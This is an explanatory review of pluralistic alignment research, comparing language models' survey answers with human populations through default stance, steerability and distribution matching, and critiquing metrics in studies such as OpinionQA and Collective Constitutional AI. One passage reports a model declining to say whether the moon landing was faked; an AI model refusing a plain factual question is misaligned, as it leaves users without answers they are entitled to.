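# Default behaviour, steerability and distribution matching in claims of pluralistic alignment

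## How a model's views are compared with a population's

Pluralistic alignment research tries to make language models serve people who hold different values. Language models are programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece, and they run the chat assistants that people consult on politics, family life or religion. To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers usually ask it a question that pollsters have already asked thousands of people, then compare the two sets of answers.

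Papers often report that a method makes a model less culturally biased or more pluralistic, which can mean three things. The method may change the model's default stance, which is how it tends to answer when the prompt names no culture, group or perspective. It may improve steerability, the model's ability to answer as a requested culture or group would, judged against evidence from that group. Or it may improve distribution matching, which means giving each answer as often as it occurs in a stated population.

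### One question, asked three ways

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an assistant built by Anthropic a survey question about sex between unmarried adults. The model could choose between "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". When the prompt named no country, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" 67.3%. In polls, about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose "morally unacceptable".

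The researchers then asked the model how someone from Russia would answer. The probability it assigned to "morally unacceptable" jumped to 73.9%, and the probability of "morally acceptable" was 0.5%. Among actual Russians, "morally acceptable" was the most common answer, at 42.1%.

One can also ask the same question repeatedly and count the replies. If this model answered the Russian version a thousand times, sampling each answer according to its probabilities, about 739 replies would condemn and 5 would approve. Of a thousand Russians, about 310 would condemn, 421 would approve, and the rest would choose something else.

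The model's default stance on this question is far less condemning than either country's public. Naming Russia raises the model's figure by 73 percentage points, from well below the Russian public's figure to well above it. When asked as a Russian, the model puts nearly three quarters of its probability on one answer, while Russians themselves are divided. A paper could cite the jump as evidence of steerability, though a critic could cite the same experiment as evidence of stereotyping.

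### Where the percentages come from

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, samples one using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, on very large collections of text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. People write example answers for the model to imitate and rate its outputs, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of output more probable.

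To compare a model's answers with survey responses, researchers can use the probability the model gives each answer before one is sampled. They write the question as multiple choice with lettered options and end the prompt where a letter should come next. Durmus and colleagues ended theirs with half a sentence that commits the model to a choice, followed by an opening bracket. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used much the same method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, ignoring every token that is not an option letter and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.50, the rescaled probabilities are 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%.

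The rescaling discards any probability that a model puts on answers other than the option letters. Santurkar and colleagues found that the average probability their models put on the letters was sometimes as low as about 30%. An assistant may also qualify its choice if it can write more than the letter. When Durmus and colleagues let their model continue, it added that as an AI system it does not make moral judgements, but the 67.3% figure does not reflect that qualification.

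Where a provider does not return probabilities, researchers have to estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With a hundred replies, the standard error of each estimated percentage is at most five percentage points. A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely answers even more likely, so the count understates the spread of the model's answers.

A model's "views" or "opinions" are shorthand for these distributions of answers. Santurkar and colleagues use the word "opinions" but deny that models have any of their own.

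### Notation

A condition is the part of a prompt that tells the model whose view to give, such as a country name or a few example answers. P_0 is the distribution of a model's answers to a question when the prompt has no condition, and P_g is the distribution under condition g. H is the distribution of answers in the whole population, and H_g is the distribution in group g. In the opening example, g is Russia, and the answer "morally unacceptable" has probability 0.008 under P_0, 0.739 under P_g and about 0.31 under H_g. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses P_0 for unconditioned behaviour.

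H and H_g depend on the choice of reference population, the people whose recorded answers are treated as the correct comparison. In a study of American opinion, H may be all US adults and H_g the Democrats among them, while in a study of many countries, US adults are one H_g among dozens. The same model answers can therefore be close to "the population" in one paper and far from it in another.

### Three distances

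To say how far a model's answers lie from a population's, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the share of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into the other, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For distributions P and Q over answers a,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

The total variation distance also equals the largest gap between P and Q on any single answer or set of answers, so a gap on one answer gives a lower bound even when the rest of the distribution is unknown. When answering as a Russian, the model gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9%, compared with about 31% among Russian respondents, so TV(P_g, H_g) is at least about 0.43.

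Jensen-Shannon distance takes a detour through the average of the two distributions, M = ½(P + Q). It measures how far P and Q each diverge from M, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages the two results and takes the square root:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂ [Q(a)/M(a)] ).

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares people's answers and the model's answers with the average of the two distributions. It runs from 0 to 1 with logarithms to base 2. A direct Kullback-Leibler comparison of people with a model is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody gave, and using the average avoids that.

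Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Many survey questions have ordered options, such as a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", and it seems wrong to treat a difference of one step the same as a difference between opposite ends of the scale. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the options are numbered 1 to N, each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps.

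Suppose a population and two models answer a four-option question as follows.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | TV from population | Wasserstein from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Both models put 0.30 too little probability on "a great deal", so each has a total variation of 0.30. Model A puts that 0.30 one step away and Model B puts it three steps away, so the error weighted by distance is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for Model A and 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 for Model B.

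Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for this reason. They divide it by its largest possible value, N − 1, and subtract the result from 1 to get a score they call alignment:

alignment = 1 − W(P, Q)/(N − 1), averaged over questions.

Model A scores 0.90 and model B 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. A model can score high on this measure by hedging. If it gave each of the four options a probability of 0.25, it would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.50 from this population and so an alignment of 0.83, well above model B's, even though its answer would carry no information about the question.

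Wasserstein distance also assumes that the options are equally spaced, and an answer such as "not a moral issue" has no natural position on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues put final options like "neither" at the midpoint and counted refusals separately. Scores from different measures are not interchangeable, since 0.8 on one may indicate a closer match than 0.8 on another.

### The surveys

OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built, holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, about 10,000 people recruited from randomly chosen US addresses. Pew also records traits such as their age, income, religion and party, so the dataset gives a distribution of answers for the public as a whole and for each of 60 groups defined by such traits. The questions cover topics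 from guns to online privacy, and all are in English and about the United States.

GlobalOpinionQA makes the same comparison across countries. Durmus and colleagues compiled its 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answer distribution and a country's, averaged over questions. The country is the smallest unit of comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging within a country hides the variety of opinion there.

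Social scientists have run the World Values Survey in waves since 1981, and it has now reached over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The survey requires a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country. Wave 7 has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. How current its results are depends on the country. Interviews took place in the United States in April and May 2017, in Russia in November and December 2017, and in India in June 2023. A model's distance from "Russians" in wave 7 is therefore its distance from Russians in late 2017, and some of that distance may reflect changes in opinion since then. Wave 8 began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026.

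### The first large comparison

Santurkar and colleagues ran OpinionQA on nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They classed four as base models and five as tuned with human feedback. All nine are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The study's design is still useful because it separated two things that later papers often conflate.

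The researchers asked each question with no context and computed the alignment of P_0 with H or with some H_g, which they call representativeness. All 60 groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

OpenAI's tuned models also leaned towards different groups of people than its base models did. The base model davinci scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, the latest OpenAI model in the test, the order reversed, with scores of 0.692 and 0.708. These differences are small, but similar ones appear for education and political ideology. The lean also varied by topic, with text-davinci-003 generally closest to liberals but closer to conservatives on religion.

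Its scores were all lower than davinci's, but the measure tends to favour models that hedge. Ada, a base model with only 350 million parameters, the smallest size in the test, had the best default scores for every income bracket and every political ideology. This is more likely because ada spread its probability widely, and a wide spread is rarely very far from the views of a divided public, than because so small a model had learned Americans' views best.

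At the other extreme, text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. It approved of Joe Biden with over 99% probability, though no group of Democrats is that unanimous. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the model was unrepresentative or had merely collapsed onto the most common answers of certain groups. They sharpened the human distributions until nearly all the weight was on each group's most common answer, then repeated the comparison on contentious topics. With this change, text-davinci-003 came close to liberals and moderates. Modal collapse means putting nearly all probability on one answer where people are divided. A researcher who compares only the most common answers cannot detect it, and would have called this model highly representative of Democrats.

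A separate experiment tested steerability. The team picked 22 groups, such as Republicans, Hindus and people without a high-school diploma, and 500 questions on which these groups often disagree. They told the model whose view to give in one of three ways: they presented group membership as the model's answer to an earlier survey question about itself, gave it a short free-text biography, or instructed it to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever method brought P_g closest to H_g.

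Steering made every model except ada modestly more like the groups it was asked to represent. The gains were usually about the same for all groups, so a model that had matched some groups less closely than others before steering still did so afterwards. After steering, text-davinci-002's scores varied least across groups, ranging from 0.795 for Muslims to 0.828 for Asian Americans.

Even the modest gains are probably slightly overstated. The default score comes from one prompt, while the steered score uses the best of three, chosen for each question by looking at the human answers. Choosing this way would produce some improvement even if the three prompts shifted the model's answers at random. Subtracting the published default scores from the steered ones would also be misleading, because the default tables cover all 1,498 questions and the steered tables cover only the 500 disputed ones.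 The researchers' own before-and-after comparison uses the 500 for both.

Santurkar and colleagues offered these comparisons as a probe and warned against optimising for them, since a model that perfectly matched the US public would also reproduce its prejudices. They left open whether a model's multiple-choice answers predict what it writes in ordinary conversation.

### Kinds of pluralism

The vocabulary that most papers now use comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a conference paper that sets out a research programme for pluralistic alignment. They define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

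- Overton pluralism: the model's response to a question contains all the reasonable answers to it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.
- Steerable pluralism: given a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, the model produces a response that faithfully reflects the attribute.
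- Distributional pluralism: for a given prompt, the model is as likely to give each response as a stated reference population is.

The scheme is still in use. For example, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies it to organisations with differing policies and classes its own problem as one of steerable pluralism.

Default stance is not one of the three kinds of pluralism. A paper might show that a model no longer answers like an American when nobody has mentioned a country. Many people care about that result, but it does not demonstrate any of the three kinds. One could treat it as distributional pluralism with an empty condition, but that would require naming the population that the unconditioned model ought to match. Sorensen and colleagues themselves ask which population that should be for a general-purpose assistant.

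The definition of steerable pluralism is also incomplete when the attribute is a group of people. An ethical theory may dictate one answer to a dilemma, but Russians gave different answers to the question about unmarried adults, and fewer than half gave the most common one, "morally acceptable". Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a range of answers may be the right target in such cases. For comparisons between models and groups in general, they recommend using whole distributions rather than averages.

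### A grid for the three targets

These terms reflect two separate choices by the researcher. The first is whether to include a condition in the prompt. The second is whether to compare only the typical answer (the most common option or the average position on a scale) or the whole spread of answers. Together, these choices give four kinds of comparison.

| | Typical answer | Whole spread |
|---|---|---|
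| **No condition** | Default stance: which answer does P_0 favour, and who else favours it? | Distribution matching for a population: how far is P_0 from H? |
| **Condition g** | Steerability: does P_g favour the answer that group g favours? | Distribution matching for a group, and the strictest test of steerability: how far is P_g from H_g? |

Comparing typical answers can rank two models in the opposite order from comparing full distributions. If 60% of a population answers yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that says yes with probability 0.99 matches the typical answer, but its total variation distance from the population is 0.39. A model that says yes with probability 0.45 is closer, at a distance of 0.15, even though its more likely answer is no.

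Santurkar and colleagues use their representativeness score to describe a model's default stance, but they calculate it from the whole distribution of answers. A low score can therefore mean that the model favours a different answer from the population, or that it favours the same answer too strongly. Telling these apart for text-davinci-003 required the extra test with sharpened distributions. The default similarity scores of Durmus and colleagues have the same ambiguity. When their model had to choose between a good democracy and "a strong economy", it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, compared with 41.2% among Americans and 83.08% among Russians. The model's most likely answer differs from the most common Russian answer but probably matches the American one, if most of the other Americans chose democracy. Even so, the distance from the American distribution is at least 0.40.

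On the question about unmarried adults, the model fails in both cells of the lower row. When told to answer as a Russian, it favours "morally unacceptable", but the most common Russian answer is "morally acceptable", so it fails even the easier test of matching the typical answer. A study that reported only how much the answer changed when the prompt named Russia would not fit in any cell, because it would not compare the model's answers with those of Russians.

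Overton pluralism does not fit on the grid, because it concerns what a single response contains, while the grid concerns how often a model gives each answer. It can also conflict with distribution matching. If a minority opinion deserves a mention, every Overton-pluralistic response should include it, but under distribution matching it should appear only in the minority's share of responses. Overton pluralism also needs long answers and its own scoring methods, and the three targets do not depend on it.

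## The default stance when no culture is named

The top row of the grid needs a prompt without a condition. This is hard to write because every prompt is in some language, and many assistants also run under instructions that their users never see.

The default stance, P_0, is the model's answers when the prompt names no culture, group or perspective. It depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten values questions to 12 models under 30 prompt variants. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a chart of countries with one axis running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular ones. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between actual countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.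 Averaging over several ordinary ways of asking is therefore safer than relying on a single prompt.

### Borderline cases

Asking a question in Arabic does not name a culture, so under this definition the answer counts as default behaviour. Some researchers would object that the language itself is a hint. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported that GPT gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese and more independent and analytic ones in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried similar tasks on eight models and found no consistent effect of language, though a few models shifted on one or two tasks. The two studies are hard to reconcile item by item because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, and Sun and Wang also made the models justify every rating.

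Even where language matters, it is a poor proxy for country. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire in a survey of everyday norms, and their answers differed. A model given the Arabic question without a country name can produce only one distribution of answers for both countries. *CULEMO* (2025), which tests how well models predict emotional reactions to events, found that adding the country's name to a prompt already in the local language raised accuracy by 5% in Arabic for Gemini 1.5 and by 21% in Hindi for GPT-4.

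Much of the disagreement arises because researchers want the default for different purposes. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) includes tests with translated questions and no country names. Language is the only cue in those tests, so it is reasonable to call it the condition. But someone in Cairo who types in Arabic is just using their own language, and the answer they get is the default for them. It therefore makes sense to report one default per language. The English default is then the one for people who write in English, and there is no more reason to treat it as neutral than the Arabic one.

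A system prompt, the text in which a company instructs an assistant before the conversation starts, is an easier case. If it mentions a country, the answer is conditioned on that country, because the model processes the system prompt and the user's question together. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) uses system prompts this way for cultural prompting. Users cannot see the system prompt, so they can mistake a conditioned answer for the model's default. For example, a customer who names no country to a Brazilian bank's chatbot sees the default behaviour of the bank's product, which is weak evidence about the underlying model.

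Prompts that describe a person without giving a nationality are harder to classify. Nguyen and Ahmad told their models "You are a human being" even in the neutral tone. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asks for the answers of a "typical person", which fall in the Catholic European zone of the map. Such phrases can discourage a model from replying that it is an AI without opinions, but they also name a perspective, that of people in general, so the answer becomes a guess about humanity. Both papers treat the result as the model's own lean, although strictly these phrases are conditions. Readers comparing published defaults should check for such wording first.

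A user's name or spelling that hints at a place is an implicit cultural condition. *MAKIEval* (2025) separates neutral prompts from explicit ones ("about a person from Spain") and implicit ones ("about Juan"). In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) built conversations with graded clues, such as a local shop or a phone number format. Models almost never identified the user's country with no clue, but were right about 80% of the time after one.

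Spelling is a weaker hint, and an English prompt often cannot avoid it because the writer has to choose between "colour" and "color". One check is to ask the model where the user comes from, with and without the cue, and see whether its guesses change. This check is strict, because a model can pick up a cue that doesn't affect its answer. Miao and colleagues found that models often identified the country but still answered in the wrong units of measurement.

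A model's refusal to answer when the prompt names no culture is part of its default behaviour. Llama3.1-8B refused Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 variants, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Neither model could be placed on the map, which requires all ten answers. Filling in missing answers is misleading. When the researchers substituted the midpoint of the scale for AceGPT's missing answer, as an illustration only, the model landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Counting refusals as a separate answer is better, but many studies have instead made the model choose.

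### Forced choices and open-ended answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how forcing a language model to pick an option affects its result on the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

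Röttger and colleagues first removed the pressure to choose an answer. Four of their ten models, three of them versions of GPT, then never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. In 95% of a sample of 100 such replies, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion. In 63% it gave arguments for both sides, and in only 6% did it refuse to engage. If a model usually lays out both sides, forcing it to answer "agree" misrepresents its default stance.

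They then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts on the same propositions, again instructing them to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5, and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition showed the reverse. These models are long out of date and the rates may not carry over to newer ones, but the objection does not depend on them, since people rarely give an assistant multiple-choice surveys.

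*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice. It concedes that the format loses nuance, but keeps it because the study needs millions of comparable responses and long answers would cost too much to generate. It also cites evidence that models lean the same political way across different questionnaires. These reasons reasonably support using forced choice to rank models or detect the direction of a lean, but they are weaker support for claims about what users read. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) similarly warns that results from single-token answers may not generalise to longer text.

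Open-ended tests have their own problems, one of which is that someone, usually another model, has to score the text. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a conflict between career and parents. None of the 840 replies was a refusal. Two other models rated how individualist each reply was, and their ratings correlated at only 0.575. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than survey answers from the relevant country. This average mostly reflects how the models advise people who have said where they are from, rather than the models' defaults, because 540 of the 840 prompts named the user's country and only 30 belonged to the English baseline that named none.

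The default in an open-ended test can also come from whoever writes its scenarios. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) used one model to write scenarios and a second to play the user and score the replies from 1 to 10 for problems such as political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 for political bias when the scenarios specified no culture, and averaged 2.72 across scenarios set in 12 countries. But the scenarios with no specified culture were mostly about Western divisions, such as the one between American conservatives and progressives, while the non-Western ones raised religion and colonial history, so some of the gap probably reflects different questions rather than different behaviour.

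### The CuE study: matching open-ended answers to countries

A survey answer can be compared with a public's answers directly. A bedtime story cannot, so a researcher needs some other way to decide which culture it fits. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, look inside the model for this. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as olive oil or British politics. Their method, called CuE for "cultural embeddings", has four steps:

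1. Collect 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1.
2. Record how strongly each feature responds to each statement, and keep the features that are most informative about the country.
3. Average the responses for each country into a profile, then subtract the mean of all 22 profiles so that what the countries share cancels out.
4. Process a newly generated answer the same way and compute its cosine similarity to each profile, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite).

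The country with the highest similarity is the best fit. In the paper's made-up example with three countries, a sentence about a warm cup of tea scores 0.96 for the United Kingdom, −0.28 for Japan and −0.60 for the United States.

The team gave the models 24 creative writing prompts that name no country. Some call for local detail ("Write me a recipe for a local dish"), while others call for an explanation of photosynthesis or a description of a sunset. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, 33.1% of the answers best fitted the United States and 26.9% best fitted the United Kingdom.

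The 60% is good evidence of a lean towards Anglophone countries among the 22 available labels, but it does not mean that a reader would recognise six answers in ten as American or British. The method assigns every answer, even the one about the sunset, to one of these labels, and there is no label for "nowhere in particular". England and Scotland have separate labels alongside the United Kingdom. The prompts are in English, which already favours English-speaking countries if language counts as a hint about culture. The signal is also noisy. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 53.2 out of 100 at naming the country behind a statement, far above the 4.5 expected from guessing but well short of reliable, partly because a statement like "tea is popular" fits several places.

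The intervention uses the same features. To steer the model towards a country, the researchers subtract the average profile of the other 21 countries from that country's profile, convert the difference back into the model's internal activity, and add it at an adjustable strength while the model writes. They summarise the result with a concentration index, which is 0 when all 22 countries are the best fit equally often. The index was 0.333 for ordinary answers, 0.115 when the prompt said "I am from" a given country, and 0.051 when the researchers steered the model internally instead.

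Khanuja and colleagues call this debiasing, but the lower figures come from pooling runs steered towards each of the 22 countries. If steering worked perfectly, each country would be the best fit for 1/22 of the pooled answers and the index would be 0, regardless of what the model writes without steering. The fall from 0.333 to 0.051 is therefore evidence of steerability. The intervention doesn't change Gemma's weights, so the model's default is the same as before once the intervention is switched off. The index also relies on the features that the intervention changes, so it would probably fall somewhat even if the text barely changed.

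### How American is the default?

Survey-style tests mostly find the same lean. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which compares models with six countries, DeepSeek-V3.1 with no cultural prompt was at a distance of 52 from the United States and 258 from China, where its developer is based. GPT-5 was also closest to the United States, but a model from the French company Mistral was closest to Japan and farthest from France.

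Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that four models' default ratings resembled the models' own estimates for the United States more than they resembled Americans' actual answers. The models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how appropriate 150 everyday acts are, first for each of 90 named societies and then with no society named. In three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own estimate for the United States, and in the fourth that estimate came second. When those ratings were compared with what people in the 90 societies had actually answered, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest.

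A model also doesn't have one default nationality for all purposes. When Miao and colleagues gave models no clue about the user's country, the most common reply was that it was unknown, and the most common guess was the United States. Qwen3-VL-32B named it 94% of the time. But when asked for a temperature or a distance, the same models mostly answered in metric units, which an American would not expect. A claim about a model's default should therefore specify the kind of question.

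### Collective Constitutional AI

Steering doesn't change a model's default stance, but training can. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to let members of the public decide how to change it. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, a website for online deliberation. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

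To choose among the statements, the team sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of agreement in one group by the share in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, which would just have missed the effective cut-off of 0.723. The team took statements in order from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list of principles at the time. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that...".

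Constitutional AI trains models using such principles in place of many human ratings. A model compares possible responses against a principle, and further training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the principles.

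The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test. On OpinionQA's American survey questions, its answers matched Americans' less closely than the other model's did, even though Americans had chosen its rules. It scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attributed this to the public model refusing more often, since its rules stressed impartiality.

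People were choosing how a chatbot should behave, and many of them evidently wanted one that keeps out of politics, so a model that follows their rules will match their survey answers badly. The experiment supports the claim that publicly chosen principles can change a model's default behaviour and reduce one measured form of bias. It does not support a claim of distribution matching, because the match got slightly worse, and it did not test steerability, because the team never asked the model to answer as a particular group. The team also had no direct measure of whether the model follows its principles, so that claim rests on suggestive examples. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow specific principles.

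*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring offers some protection, because either group can block a statement by rejecting it, but it protects only the groups that the clustering finds. If 5% of one group strongly object to a rule, that group still counts as 95% in favour.

### What a good default would be

Even with perfect control over training, a developer would have to decide what to aim at. Suppose 80% of people in country A answer yes to a question and 20% in country B do. Total variation distance obeys the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

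TV(P_0, H_A) + TV(P_0, H_B) ≥ TV(H_A, H_B) = 0.60.

Any default is at least 0.30 from one of the two countries, because its distances from them add up to at least 0.60. A default of answering yes half the time is equally far from both and matches neither.

Making a model's default answers less American still favours some views over others, because probability taken from one answer has to go to another. On a yes-or-no question, a model that becomes less American becomes more like whoever gives the other answer more often. A paper that reports only a greater distance from the US does not show whose views its model now resembles. An even split among countries, the zero point of the CuE index, is also a choice, since it gives Greece the same weight as India, which has more than a hundred times as many people.

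When no culture is named, the usual default is a hedged or neutral reply. This may well be the least bad option for contested questions, but it is still a stance. Someone who thinks abortion is plainly wrong, or plainly a right, will not regard "thoughtful people disagree" as neutral. Models can also be cautious about questions that have a factual answer. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's principles declined to reply, while the model trained on the public's principles explained why the landing was real.

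People can still prefer bland output. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and models draw from stories. The models overused widely shared values such as security and benevolence and underused contested ones such as power, yet readers from different cultures preferred the models' morals to human ones in every comparison. A developer guided by user ratings would have little reason to make the models' morals less bland.

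Another option is to infer where the user is from and adapt the response. Miao and colleagues think this is relatively safe for units of measurement, which are standardised within a country. For values, they warn of echo chambers, stereotypes and mistakes about people who belong to two cultures.

Model developers have largely settled on a cautious default that others can adjust. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Some rules hold whatever anyone asks, and others are defaults that an application's developer or user can override. One default is to treat contested topics objectively and describe the significant positions fairly.

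Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution replaced a list of standalone principles like the one Huang and colleagues used for comparison. It fixes a few hard constraints. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust much of the rest, and users can do so within the limits operators set. Unless told otherwise, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but an operator running a debating exercise could ask for one-sided arguments.

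Both sets of rules describe how a model should answer, and neither company names a population whose views the default should match. The rules also describe intended behaviour, so a researcher would still have to test whether the model behaves that way. An operator's adjustment can itself act as a condition, so a test without a system prompt and a test of a finished product may measure different defaults of the same model.

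## Steerability to a requested culture

Researchers who call a model steerable may mean that its answers change when the prompt names a group, that the change brings them closer to the group's real answers, or that the answers it then gives are close to the group's real ones.

### Movement, direction and arrival

The size of the change is D(P_0, P_g), where D is a distance between distributions, such as total variation. Calculating it takes no human data at all, so it cannot show that a model represents anyone. For the direction of the change, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives this measure:

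Δ_g = D(P_0, H_g) − D(P_g, H_g).

The first term is the distance between the model's default answers and group g's answers. The second is the distance that remains when the prompt names the group. A positive Δ_g means that naming the group brought the model's answers closer to the group's, but the second term shows whether they match.

Suppose 70% of a group answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and four models answer as follows. With only two options, the total variation distance is the difference between the group's share of yes answers and the model's.

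| | Yes by default | Yes when asked as the group | Movement | Distance before | Distance after | Δ_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Model C | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model D | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Model B moves more than three times as far as Model A but improves less, because it overshoots. Model D moves a long way and ends up farther from the group than it started. Model C has a Δ_g of almost zero but is the most faithful of the four, because its default already fits the group and it has little room to improve. Δ_g can never exceed the starting distance, so ranking models by Δ_g alone favours those whose defaults fit the group poorly.

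For total variation distance, the triangle inequality gives Δ_g ≤ D(P_0, P_g), so the improvement cannot exceed the change in the model's answers. A model whose answers stay the same therefore cannot have improved, but a large change does not guarantee improvement.

The assistant that Durmus and colleagues asked about sex between unmarried adults resembles Model D. Naming Russia raised the share of "morally unacceptable" answers by 0.73, but the distance from Russians on that answer grew from about 0.30 to 0.43, so Δ_g is about −0.13. Counting all four options could change the sign, because the default put 67.3% on "depends on the situation", an answer that at most 27% of Russians chose.

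### Two tests with Hofstede's survey

Many tests of steerability name a country in the system prompt, a technique called cultural prompting. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) tried this, and *The American Ghost in the Machine* later combined it with the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey that Geert Hofstede and Michael Minkov designed to score countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and long-term orientation. Eight models each completed the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. The paper measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the absolute differences between their scores on the six dimensions.

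Five of the eight models were closest to the United States by default. Naming the country reduced the total distance across the six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 23.6%, from 1,037 to 792 (the paper prints 30.87%, which results from dividing by the later figure). Llama 3.1, the exception, moved away from the requested country in five of six cases.

The totals combine very different results for different countries. Summed over the eight models, the distance from India fell by 22% when the prompt named India, while the distance from France rose by 14% when it named France. When prompted for France, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was at a distance of 60 from the United States and 209 from France.

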